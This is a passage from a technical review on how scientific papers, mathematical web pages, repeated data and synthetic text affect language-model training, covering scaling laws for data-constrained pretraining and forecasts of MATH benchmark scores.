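Azerbayev and colleagues varied the share of papers, but only within a narrow range. In short runs with the smaller model, they tried six mixtures of papers, web pages and code, and measured how well each resulting model predicted the text of MATH's training problems. The best mixture had two parts papers, four parts web pages and one part code, and gave a perplexity of 1.478. Swapping the shares of papers and web pages raised the perplexity to 1.487, a difference of 0.006 nats per token.

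Proof-Pile-2 contains about twice as many tokens of papers as of web pages, but the Llemma team weighted the web pages far more heavily than their share of the tokens. This was an early sign that training on web pages improves competition mathematics more than training on papers does. The evidence is weak because the differences between mixtures were tiny and every mixture was at least a quarter papers.

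### DeepSeekMath's comparison of corpora

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the training sources directly. The researchers trained separate copies of a general 1.3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on several corpora, using 150 billion tokens for each. Two of the corpora consisted mostly or entirely of arXiv papers. OpenWebMath and the DeepSeekMath Corpus came from the web, and Proof-Pile-2 mixed papers with web pages and code.

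To build the DeepSeekMath Corpus, Shao and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise pages like those in OpenWebMath and used it to search a large web archive. They then looked for websites where the classifier had found many such pages, marked the mathematical parts of those sites by hand and retrained the classifier with the added examples. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages. They removed pages that contained benchmark questions or answers.

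| Training text | Corpus size (tokens) | Average passes | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU science and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| MathPile (over 85% arXiv) | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 15.7% |
| arXiv papers in LaTeX | 28.0 billion | 5 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% | 29.6% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
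| DeepSeekMath Corpus | 120.2 billion | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 33.1% |

Training on papers left the GSM8K and MATH scores almost unchanged, but training on mathematical web pages raised them several-fold. Repetition doesn't explain why the papers helped so little, because the model made twice as many passes through OpenWebMath as through the arXiv papers and still improved much more.

Shao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 40 billion tokens of each arXiv corpus. Its MATH score fell from 12.5% to 11.5% with MathPile and to 11.1% with the LaTeX papers. On a test of formal proofs that a computer can check, its score fell from 21.7% to 16.4% with MathPile and to 11.9% with the LaTeX papers. Some scores improved. On a multiple-choice test from Chinese university entrance exams, the score rose from 21.1% to about 25% with either corpus.

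Some of the declines may have little to do with mathematical knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 9.0% after training on LaTeX papers. Azerbayev and colleagues saw below-chance scores from Code Llama and attributed them largely to the model failing to finish its reasoning with a valid answer. A model that has just trained only on papers could easily have the same trouble. It could also have forgotten other abilities, because these runs included no general text.

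Shao and colleagues warned readers to take the result "with a grain of salt". They had not tested whether papers help with other tasks, such as turning a formal proof into ordinary mathematical prose, or when combined with other training text, or in larger models. They also kept papers in the training data for their final model, which had 7 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, 10% of them from arXiv and 56% from the DeepSeekMath Corpus. It solved 36.2% of MATH, slightly more than the 540-billion-parameter Minerva.

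In the corpus comparison, training on Proof-Pile-2, which combines OpenWebMath with scientific papers and code, produced modestly higher scores on GSM8K and MATH than training on OpenWebMath alone. The papers may have helped, but the gain could also have come from the added code or from repeating the web pages less often.

These results are consistent with the success of Minerva and Llemma, because both teams trained their models on papers and web pages together. But DeepSeekMath's comparison gives reason to doubt that the papers contributed much to that success.

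### Why papers might teach so little

One explanation is that papers leave out much of the working. Taylor and colleagues point out that people do small steps in their heads and write down only the main ones. Suppose a proof goes from one equation to another with the words "it follows that", although an expert would need ten lines of algebra to connect them. A model trained on the proof has to predict the second equation without seeing the algebra, so the proof gives it no example to follow when a later problem requires those ten lines.

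The benchmarks also favour training on web pages. GSM8K and MATH test school and competition mathematics, and the web has many such problems with worked solutions. Azerbayev and colleagues found long word-for-word overlaps with OpenWebMath for about 7% of MATH's test problems. In a sample of 100 overlaps, half of the web pages included a solution with the right answer. Llemma didn't do noticeably better on the problems with overlaps, so memorised answers probably don't explain its score. Still, training on thousands of similar solutions gives a model practice at what the benchmarks test, and a paper on algebraic geometry doesn't, even if it contains far more mathematics.

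Small models may also lack the capacity to learn from dense text. Most of what a paper says depends on earlier definitions and on knowledge its readers already have, and a model without that knowledge can do little more than imitate the style. DeepSeekMath's comparison offers only limited evidence on this. Papers failed to help at both 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit at 100 billion. Galactica models recalled equations steadily better as size increased up to 120 billion parameters, but recalling an equation is easier than using it in a proof.

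These explanations have different consequences for a forecast of automated science. If the benchmarks are the problem, training on papers may improve research skills that nobody measured. If the missing steps are the problem, more papers of the same kind would help only slowly, and the steps would have to come from another source. If model size is the problem, most scaling studies could underestimate how useful papers would be to a frontier model, because they use small models.

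### Raw and rewritten papers

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested some of these explanations in a large experiment, *Data Darwinism Part I*. They first trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 930 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. They left out scientific books and papers so that any later benefit would be easier to trace. The models probably still learned some science, because the team kept about 97% of a large web collection.

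Each model then trained on another 600 billion tokens. One copy continued with the original mixture, and another trained with half of its text from scientific books and papers. Including general text also addressed one of the gaps that Shao and colleagues listed.

Qin and colleagues used a program to read the scientific text from scanned pages, then removed duplicates and unsuitable documents. Next, a language model deleted reference lists and page headers and repaired broken equations. Finally, a larger model, Qwen3-235B, rewrote many of the papers, filling in skipped steps, explaining technical terms and adding analogies.

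Adding the scientific text without cleaning or rewriting it gave negligible improvement over the original mixture. Cleaning raised the average benchmark score by 0.38 percentage points, and cleaning and rewriting together raised it by 1.36. In the main comparison, the fully processed corpus raised the average score across more than 20 benchmarks by 2.12 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.95 points for the larger one.

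Qin and colleagues also wrote a benchmark better suited to the material, using multiple-choice questions based on books and papers held out of the training text. The processed corpus raised scores on these questions by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 8.40 for the larger, while raw papers gave almost no improvement. This counts against the idea that raw papers fail to help only because the usual benchmarks test school mathematics. But before the extra training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored just 19% on the questions drawn from papers, compared with 14% for guessing among seven options, so the questions could be too hard to reveal a small improvement in a small model.

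The benefit of rewriting fits the explanation that papers omit too much of the working, but it could also come from knowledge that Qwen3-235B adds when it fills in missing derivations. Qwen3-235B is far larger than the models trained on its text, and using it for the rewriting instead of a smaller model raised the score by another 0.52 points. To separate the two effects, researchers could have Qwen3-235B generate the same amount of explanatory text without access to the papers, and train a third model on the result.

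The new questions may also favour models trained on the rewritten text, because another Qwen3 model wrote the questions and their wording may resemble that text. This can't explain all of the gains, since scores also rose on established benchmarks, but it could partly explain why the gains on the new questions were larger.

The rewriting model worked on pieces of 1,024 tokens, about a fifth of the average paper in Epoch's forecast, so it could expand a compressed calculation but not check whether a conclusion followed from an assumption several pages earlier. Qin and colleagues found that lengthening the context of the model being trained from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens added a further 0.80 points once that model had adapted. This is some evidence that short windows miss useful information.

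The same papers can thus give almost no benefit or a clear one, depending on how they are prepared. *Data Darwinism* divides data preparation into ten levels, from collecting raw files to simulating whole environments. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) applies these levels to every source in a later open training corpus, including its scientific text. Other developers' results would be easier to compare if they published similar records.

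### Low loss without much problem-solving

A model can become better at predicting papers without becoming noticeably better at mathematics. In *ArXiv-to-Model*, Gupta (2026) trained a 1.36-billion-parameter model from scratch on papers in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. After 52 billion tokens, its loss on held-out scientific text was 1.438 nats, a perplexity of about 4.2.

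Gupta ran no mathematics benchmarks, but Shao and colleagues tested a model of almost the same size after training it on 150 billion tokens of arXiv papers. It solved 3.4% of the competition problems in MATH. The comparison is inexact because the two models used different tokenizers and training recipes. Still, Gupta's model would probably fail nearly all of these problems, even though it predicts papers well.

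This result suggests that loss on papers can start to fall long before a model makes any progress on hard problems. It doesn't refute the Direct Approach, because the model's papers would be easy to tell from human ones. Under the Harvard law for Proof-Pile-2, a model of this size trained on this much text would have a reducible loss of 0.17 nats per token, so an ideal judge would recognise its writing after about 10 tokens.

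The same Harvard law predicts a total loss of 1.50 nats for Gupta's model, only 0.06 above the measured value. This doesn't confirm the law, because the tokenizers differ and Proof-Pile-2 contains web pages and code as well as papers.

Gupta's 24 training runs varied the amount of data, the training settings and the way the papers were processed, but not the size of the model. He gives the size of the corpus as 80 gigabytes in one place and 200 in another. The work is more useful as a guide to the practical problems of preparing papers for training than as a measurement of scaling.

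### Why a few model sizes do not make a scaling law

Galactica comes closest to providing a law for scientific papers, because Taylor and colleagues measured the held-out loss of five sizes of model on one corpus. But all five trained on the same number of tokens. With D fixed, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = (E + B/D^β) + A/N^α

The final losses can help to estimate A and α, but they reveal only the sum in brackets. They can't show how much of that sum is the irreducible loss E and how much would disappear with more data. The difference matters for a forecast. If the Harvard law for Proof-Pile-2 applied to Galactica, and if repeated tokens were as useful as new ones, the data penalty would be

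3590/(4.5 × 10^11)^0.43 ≈ 0.035 nats

Someone who mistook the sum in brackets for E would overestimate the irreducible loss by 0.035 nats, which is twice the reducible loss that Epoch's median judge allows.

Losses from earlier in the Galactica runs don't solve the problem, because the learning rate was still falling at those points. After the first 106 billion tokens, the models were also training on repeated documents, while D in the Chinchilla formula is the amount of new text.

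The largest models add less information about scaling than their size suggests. Under the same Harvard law, going from 30 billion to 120 billion parameters would reduce the loss by only 0.009 nats. A small change in the training settings could hide such a difference, and the listed peak learning rate for the largest Galactica model is less than a tenth of that for the next largest.

Minerva has a different problem, which is that its larger models trained on fewer new tokens. Going from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters raised the MATH score by 13.5 points, but going from 62 billion to 540 billion raised it by only 6.0. The gain may have shrunk because larger models had begun to benefit less from their size, or because the largest model had trained on less than a quarter as much technical text as the middle one. The three scores can't distinguish between these explanations, which would lead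 to very different forecasts.

Llemma has only two model sizes, and the two models were also trained on different amounts of text. Infinitely many curves pass through two points. A third point would rule some out, but fitting a curve with three free parameters would use all three points and leave none to test the fit.

Even a well-designed set of benchmark scores would be harder to extrapolate than a set of losses. Qin and colleagues found that scientific text raised the larger model's score by 2.95 points and the smaller one's by 2.12, and concluded that larger models make better use of such text. They may be right, but the two models started from different levels, so equal gains in ability could have produced different gains in score. Two model sizes are also too few to show whether the advantage would keep growing.

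To fit a scaling law, researchers would need to vary model size and the amount of new text separately, and measure loss on papers no model had seen. Qin and colleagues have released 496 billion tokens of cleaned and rewritten scientific text, along with their base models. Researchers could train small models of several sizes on the cleaned papers and on the rewritten ones, then test them all on untouched papers. This would show whether the added explanations lower the loss on real scientific writing or only improve benchmark scores.

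## When mathematics and papers run out: repeated and synthetic text

The scaling laws described so far assume that a developer can always find more text. That is roughly true of web pages, but the supply of mathematics and scientific papers is limited. A developer who runs short can repeat the text, mix it with general text or have a model write more. The Chinchilla formula covers none of these, so researchers have fitted new laws for them.

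### How much text there is

The largest open collections of mathematics come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) estimate that mathematics makes up less than 1% of the archive. They compared their collection with earlier ones, including OpenWebMath, FineMath and *MegaMath* (2025). The table compares their counts with the amounts of scientific writing in corpora from earlier sections.

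| Text | Date | Tokens | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 2023 | 15 billion | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| FineMath, pages scoring 3 or more | 2025 | 34 billion | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| MegaMath-Web | April 2025 | 264 billion | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| Nemotron-CC-Math, pages scoring 3 or more | August 2025 | 133 billion | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
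| Nemotron-CC-Math, pages scoring 4 or more | August 2025 | 52 billion | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| Papers in Galactica's corpus | 2022 | 88 billion | 83% of 106 billion |
| arXiv papers in Proof-Pile-2 | 2023 | 29 billion | Azerbayev and colleagues |
| Scientific books and papers, cleaned and rewritten | 2026 | 496 billion | *Data Darwinism* |
| 120 million papers at 5,600 tokens each | Average length in 2014 | 670 billion | Epoch's inputs |

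The mathematics collections overlap, so their sizes can't be added. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took their web addresses from the earlier collections and extracted the pages again, because older software had often dropped or garbled the equations. They then used a 14-billion-parameter language model to remove menus and convert the formulas to LaTeX.

Better extraction mattered more than the number of tokens. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a further 300 billion tokens, 30% of them from one mathematics collection. The model solved 44.2% of MATH problems when that collection was Nemotron-CC-Math, 34.6% when it was FineMath and 31.6% when it was MegaMath-Web, the largest of the three. The scores in the table come from a classifier that rates pages higher for reasoning suited to middle and high schools, so even the best-rated pages may contain little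 research mathematics.

The last row is a rough estimate of the size of the scientific literature, based on the number and average length of papers in Epoch's source. It leaves out papers that the source missed and any published since. The 496 billion tokens from *Data Darwinism* are not directly comparable, because they include books and explanations that a language model added.

Developers can't freely use all of this writing. Many journals charge for subscriptions, which may not include the right to copy papers into a public corpus. Open corpora rely heavily on arXiv partly because anyone can read the manuscripts that authors post there. The papers that remain unavailable are therefore likely to come disproportionately from fields that use arXiv less, such as chemistry and medicine.

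Even the whole literature is small compared with a large training run. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, so the compute-optimal number of tokens is

D = √(20C/6)

At Liu's figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a training run would need 8.2 trillion tokens. Nemotron-CC-Math would supply 1.6% of them, and the 120 million papers would supply 8%. A run with 50 times as much compute would need 58 trillion tokens, of which these sources would supply 0.2% and 1.2%, respectively.

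Some developers already train on the same mathematical text more than once. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists 73 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math, used four times. Counting the repeats, they make up only 1.3% of the mixture, which implies a total of about 22 trillion tokens.

### What a second reading is worth

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and others published a scaling law for repeated text that many later studies build on. It replaces the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give it as

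D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost fully and later ones add less and less. The study found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text and that gains ended at around 40.

D_eff can't exceed U × (1 + R*), however many times the model reads the text. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law and got an R* of 23.8 on the 2023 runs and 7.8 on their own runs. Unlimited repetition is therefore equivalent to having about 25 times as much original text by the first estimate and 9 times as much by the second.

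This limit matters for the Direct Approach. Suppose a model with unlimited parameters were trained only on the 120 million papers, and that the Harvard law for Proof-Pile-2 applied to them. One pass would leave a data penalty of 0.029 nats per token, more than the 0.017 that Epoch's median judge allows. Endless repetition would lower the penalty to 0.012 or 0.007, depending on R*. That would satisfy the median judge but not one who is only 10 times slower than ideal, whose limit is 0.003. Under these assumptions, no amount of compute could meet that stricter limit without more papers.

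Even this is optimistic, because repeated text can do harm. A model that reads the same documents too often starts to memorise them, and its loss on new text rises. The 2023 law can't represent this because its effective number of tokens never falls. Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens fully and add a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. The formula was fitted to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, and the runs with repeated text went up to 500 million parameters and 16 passes. On those runs, it explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

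The two laws also predict different optimal models. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 law predicts that a model with 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes over the data, is best. A version of the new law with three more fitted constants predicts 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a lower perplexity (17.7, compared with 19.3).

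They traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla coefficients that the 2023 analysis had borrowed from another team's experiments. Those coefficients explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 runs that did not repeat data. Refitting them to those runs raised the figure to 99%, and the old law then also favoured larger models. This is another case in which applying one laboratory's law to another's models changed the conclusion.

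Training settings affect how much repetition a model tolerates. One such setting is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. When it was ten times the usual value, P fell from 0.023 to 0.007. But stronger weight decay also raised the loss when the text wasn't repeated, so it is worth using only when text is scarce enough.

Another law from May 2026 keeps the number of unique training examples, D, separate from the total number processed, T. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use

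L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three parts of h represent too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. The predicted loss can't exceed L₀ however large h becomes, whereas the Chinchilla formula gives an infinite loss as the data shrink to nothing.

Under this law, if training is unlimited but the number of unique examples is fixed, the loss is lowest at a certain model size, and adding parameters beyond it raises the loss. Even at that size, the loss is higher than E. If the law holds for papers, the loss of a model trained on a fixed stock of them would not reach their entropy, even with unlimited compute.

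Bryant and Liu tested the formula on two image datasets, a physics simulation, and TinyStories, and refitted it to five published sets of language-model results. Its predictions for runs left out of the fit had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. Lovelace and colleagues used only FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu, and the 2023 runs on web text. Neither study fitted its law to mathematics or scientific papers, so the size of the overfitting penalty for such text remains unknown.

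### Mixing papers with general text

A developer short of papers would rarely train on papers alone. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple, 2026) examines training when only one part of the mixture is scarce. It reports more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The main experiments limited German text to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with as much English as the run needed.

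In these mixtures, the best number of passes over the German text reached 15 to 20, more than the four that developers commonly treat as the limit. Sedova and colleagues think the constant supply of new English text reduces overfitting.

Unlike the other two laws from May 2026, theirs was tested on mathematics. They limited OpenWebMath to 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens and mixed it with web pages. In a separate experiment with a 101-million-parameter model, they mixed web pages with Wikipedia and peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers. The best number of passes depended on how much scarce text there was, so the figure of 15 to 20 is not a general limit. With 20 million tokens of Wikipedia and 100 million of papers, the best number reached about 30 in a 30-billion-token run. With 25 times as much of each, it stayed below about 7.

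Their law first calculates the number of passes:

r = h × D_total/D_target

D_target is the number of unique tokens of scarce text, D_total is the length of the run, and h is the share of the run that goes to the scarce text. The law then combines the two kinds of text into one effective number of tokens:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_target × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

L = E + C/N^β + B × N^δ/D_eff^α + γ × h

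The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one. General tokens always count fully because the model sees each one only once. The factor N^δ makes a shortage of data more harmful in larger models, and the term γh penalises a large share of scarce text.

The formula applies only when the model reads all the scarce text at least once. It also wrongly predicts that loss will keep falling if the mixture stays fixed, because D_eff keeps growing. In the experiments, loss eventually rose when the scarce text was repeated too often. The formula can therefore help choose a mixture for a run of known length, but it can't show when that run should stop.

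Sedova and colleagues tested the formula by leaving the largest model out of the fit. For mathematics, it explained 73% of the variation in that model's loss, a figure that gives more weight to runs with heavy repetition. Using it to plan training would have wasted 24% of the training tokens, compared with 97% for a formula that ignored repetition. An older formula, in which each repeat has less effect than the one before, would have wasted slightly less, at 22%.

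### Does a larger model need fewer passes?

Two later studies seem to disagree about whether these results carry over to much larger models. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, took 100 million tokens from Proof-Pile-2 and made them 80% of the training mixture. A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes over these tokens than with 8, but an 80-million-parameter model did better with 8. At 520 million parameters, the loss with 8 passes was lower than with 16 by about 0.52 nats in one set of runs and 0.51 in another, while 4 passes did worse than 8. For comparison, Epoch's median judge allows a total reducible loss of 0.017 nats.

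The same trend appeared on papers from PubMed, where the best number of passes among those tested fell from 11 at 200 million parameters to 8 at 520 million. Reusing the best number from an 80-million-parameter model would have raised the larger model's loss by 0.85 nats.

By contrast, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best number of passes rises slightly with model size. They gave larger models proportionally more training text, keeping tokens per parameter constant at more than 100. Wang and Kanamori held the amount of text fixed, so at any given number of passes their larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. When Li and colleagues did the same, they too found that larger models needed fewer passes.

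The Apple results fit this explanation. With 50 million German tokens available, the best share of German in the training mixture was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. If those shares apply to full runs of about 100 tokens per parameter, both models trained on the German text about 20 times.

Li and colleagues also compared mathematics, code, Wikipedia and medical text, using amounts between a fortieth and a tenth of the training budget. Mathematics did best with about five passes and the others with fewer. Domains with a lower loss tolerated more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94. Their explanation is that once a model has learned the regular patterns in a text, it can only go on to fit the noise. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four kinds of text at several sizes.

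Li and colleagues' five passes are compatible with Apple's 15 to 20, because Apple's smallest German set made up at most half a percent of a full run, a much smaller share than any Li and colleagues tested. In Apple's experiment where Wikipedia and papers together made up a tenth of the budget, the best number of passes was below seven, close to Li and colleagues' result for mathematics.

The timing of scarce text in training also matters. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a team at DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and then on 300 million tokens of mathematical proofs or chemistry. For some models, the first stage also included the specialised text, which made up as much as 5% of the mixture and was repeated about 33 times. These models ended with a loss 1.5% lower on proofs and 0.8% lower on chemistry than the others. On proofs, they also outperformed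 a model three times as large that was trained on the specialised text only in the second stage. Continued pretraining alone may therefore understate how much a model could learn from scarce papers if they were included from the start.

### Having a model write more

A language model can produce as much text as a developer will pay for, but the new text is useful only if a model learns something from it. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, measured this for mathematics. They selected mathematical pages from FineWeb-Edu and had language models write questions, some based on a single page and others combining concepts from several. Language models then wrote the answers.

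They continued the training of three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on up to 7.4 million of these examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. The share of MATH problems that each model got wrong followed a "rectified" scaling law:

error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D is the amount of synthetic text, and D_l represents what the model had already learned about mathematics. Without D_l, the formula would give an infinite error at D = 0, even though the model can already solve some problems. Here E is the lowest achievable error on MATH, not the entropy of any text.

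The first row of the table gives measured scores, and the others are Qin and colleagues' predictions from the fitted curves.

| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 10 billion | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| 50 billion | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion | 84.4% | 83.2% |

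Qin and colleagues conclude that gains flatten at about 300 billion tokens, and that the larger model approaches its best score after 1 trillion tokens and the smaller one after 4 trillion. All of these figures are extrapolated. The largest experiment used 67 times fewer tokens than the flattening point and almost 900 times fewer than 4 trillion. In the fitted curves, the smaller model also overtakes the larger one somewhere between 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. That is hard to believe, and a small error in either estimate of E would be enough to cause it.

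In the experiment, adding more synthetic questions steadily improved scores up to 4.5 billion tokens. But a benchmark of competition problems can't show whether synthetic text lowers the loss on research papers, and question-and-answer sets are closer to fine-tuning data than to papers.

For the Direct Approach, there is also a theoretical limit. Suppose a student model trains only on papers written by another model, the generator, and learns to imitate them perfectly. Its loss on real papers would be

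H(papers) + KL(papers‖generator)

which is the generator's own loss. However many papers the generator writes, the student can't predict human papers better than the generator does. To get past this limit, the training text must contain information that the generator lacked. Real papers can supply it if the generator rewrites them instead of inventing new ones. So can a program that checks answers and discards the wrong ones, though such a program is much easier to write for a calculation than for a claim about cells.

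Rewriting real papers helped in *Data Darwinism*, though some of the benefit may have come from the rewriting model's own knowledge. If so, the method would help small models catch up with large ones but do less for a developer that already has the best available model.

Developers use synthetic text on a large scale anyway. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* lists about 630 billion tokens from one collection of synthetic web text, more than twice the number from the repeated mathematics.

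### An example with 50 billion tokens

Suppose a developer has 50 billion tokens of papers and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a 25-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens. Training only on the papers would take 16 passes. The table shows predictions for this model after different numbers of passes, from the simplest law by Lovelace and colleagues with their coefficients for web text.

| Passes | Data penalty (nats) | Overfitting penalty (nats) | Sum (nats) |
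|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.046 | 0.113 |
| 8 | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.135 |
| 16 | 0.041 | 0.173 | 0.213 |

For example, 16 passes means 15 repeats. With half a parameter per unique token, the overfitting penalty is 0.02305 × 15 × 0.5 = 0.173. The best result comes after about three passes, or 150 billion tokens. Training on papers for the rest of the budget would make the model worse.

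The version of the law with three more constants puts the best result at two passes, but its overfitting penalty after 16 passes is 2.1 nats instead of 0.17. The two versions differ this much because the model in the example is 50 times larger than any in the repeated-text runs that Lovelace and colleagues used to estimate the penalty. Both versions suggest stopping early, but their loss predictions for this example are unreliable.

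Adding general text would let the developer use the whole budget. The papers amount to 6% of the 800 billion tokens, within the range that Li and colleagues tested, so their result for mathematics suggests about five passes over the papers, or 250 billion tokens, with 550 billion tokens of general text. The Apple experiment with Wikipedia and papers suggests at most seven passes, or 350 billion tokens of papers. Both estimates come from runs with more than 100 tokens per parameter, while the developer's run has 32, and a model with less training text per parameter may need fewer passes.

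The developer could check this with a pilot run, but would have to shrink the stock of papers as well as the model. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that small experiments often mislead because scarce text repeats less in them than in the full run. A 250-million-parameter model trained on 8 billion tokens would have the same number of tokens per parameter as the full run and use one ten-thousandth of the compute. At the planned mixture, 2.5 billion of those tokens would come from papers. If the developer drew them from the full 50 billion, the model would never see the same paper twice, so the pilot could not measure overfitting from repetition. Drawing them from a sample of 500 million tokens would give the same five passes as the full run.

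## Predicting solved mathematics problems from training compute

A model can predict mathematical text well and still get the answers wrong, so forecasting its ability also requires relating loss to the number of problems solved. A 2020 study found smooth scaling curves for simple computer-generated problems, but a 2021 forecast for competition problems overestimated the necessary model size by 24 orders of magnitude. Newer scaling laws are more accurate, but only for models not much larger than those used to fit them.

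### Problems generated by a program

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models on problems from a generator that can produce an unlimited number of them, on topics such as arithmetic, algebra, calculus and probability. The models received whole questions as input, but the loss included only the characters of the answers.

The generator has a difficulty setting, which ran from 3 to 10 in training and was 12 in the main test. On these harder problems, the loss followed

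L = 0.14 + (C/(1.4 × 10^(−5)))^(−0.17)

where C is compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The table compares this fit with those for other kinds of data. The last column follows from the exponents.

| Data | Floor (nats per token) | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59 times |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38 times |
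| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 140 times |
| Language | None fitted | 0.048 | – |

The exponent for mathematics is within the range for images and close to the 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla fit. The language exponent isn't comparable because it describes the whole loss. Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate a floor to subtract for language, and subtracting one would have made the exponent larger.

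Mathematics allows a rare check of a fitted loss floor, E, against a known entropy. Each question has one right answer, so a perfect solver would have a loss of zero. Yet the fit against compute gives a floor of 0.14 nats per character, and a fit against model size gives 0.28. One likely reason is that the test problems lie outside the training range, so the floor includes the divergence between the two sets of problems. Weight decay may also have distorted the compute curve, and the largest models had not fully converged. A forecaster who mistook the fitted floor for the entropy would be off by at least 0.14 nats per character, which is far too large an error for the Direct Approach.

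Henighan and colleagues also tested difficulty levels from 1 to 19. The loss at each level followed a fairly smooth curve as models grew, with its own exponent and floor. But models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder, unfamiliar problems, so a larger model was better at these only because it had learned the familiar ones better.

On two types of probability problem, larger models had a higher loss than some smaller ones but got more answers right. This can happen when a model becomes overconfident. Suppose one model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong answer 0.6. Its loss is 0.92 nats per answer, and it gets every problem wrong. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on four problems in five and 0.001 on the fifth. It solves 80% of the problems, but its loss is 1.39 nats per answer.

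### The forecast of 10^35 parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH benchmark, which has 12,500 competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing. A program marks only the final answer to each problem. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics solved 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

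Language models did much worse. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, solved 5.4%, and one 15 times larger solved 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that every tenfold increase in parameters would add the same number of percentage points, and estimated that a score of 40% would take about 10^35 parameters. The two GPT-2 scores reproduce this figure:

(6.9 − 5.4)/log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.28 points per tenfold increase

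(40 − 6.9)/1.28 ≈ 26 tenfold increases

1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 ≈ 10^35 parameters

Extrapolating this far magnifies any error in the slope. With 5,000 test problems, the difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 0.5, if the errors in the two scores are independent. Changing the difference by one standard error moves the estimate to about 10^29 or 10^47 parameters. If accuracy instead grew as a power of the number of parameters, the same two scores would imply that 40% accuracy requires about 4 × 10^17 parameters.

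None of these estimates is close to what happened. In June 2022, little more than a year after the forecast, Lewkowycz and colleagues reported that Minerva scored 43.4% with 62 billion parameters. This score used majority voting, which takes the most common of 256 answers to each problem. No version of Minerva passed 40% with a single answer per problem.

The forecast assumed that the training text, the way models answered and the number of attempts would all stay the same. It did not account for Minerva's training on technical text, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen how much the choice of training text matters. When they trained their GPT-2 models on millions of extra exercises, mostly generated by a program, the smallest model scored about as well as a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that had not been trained on them.

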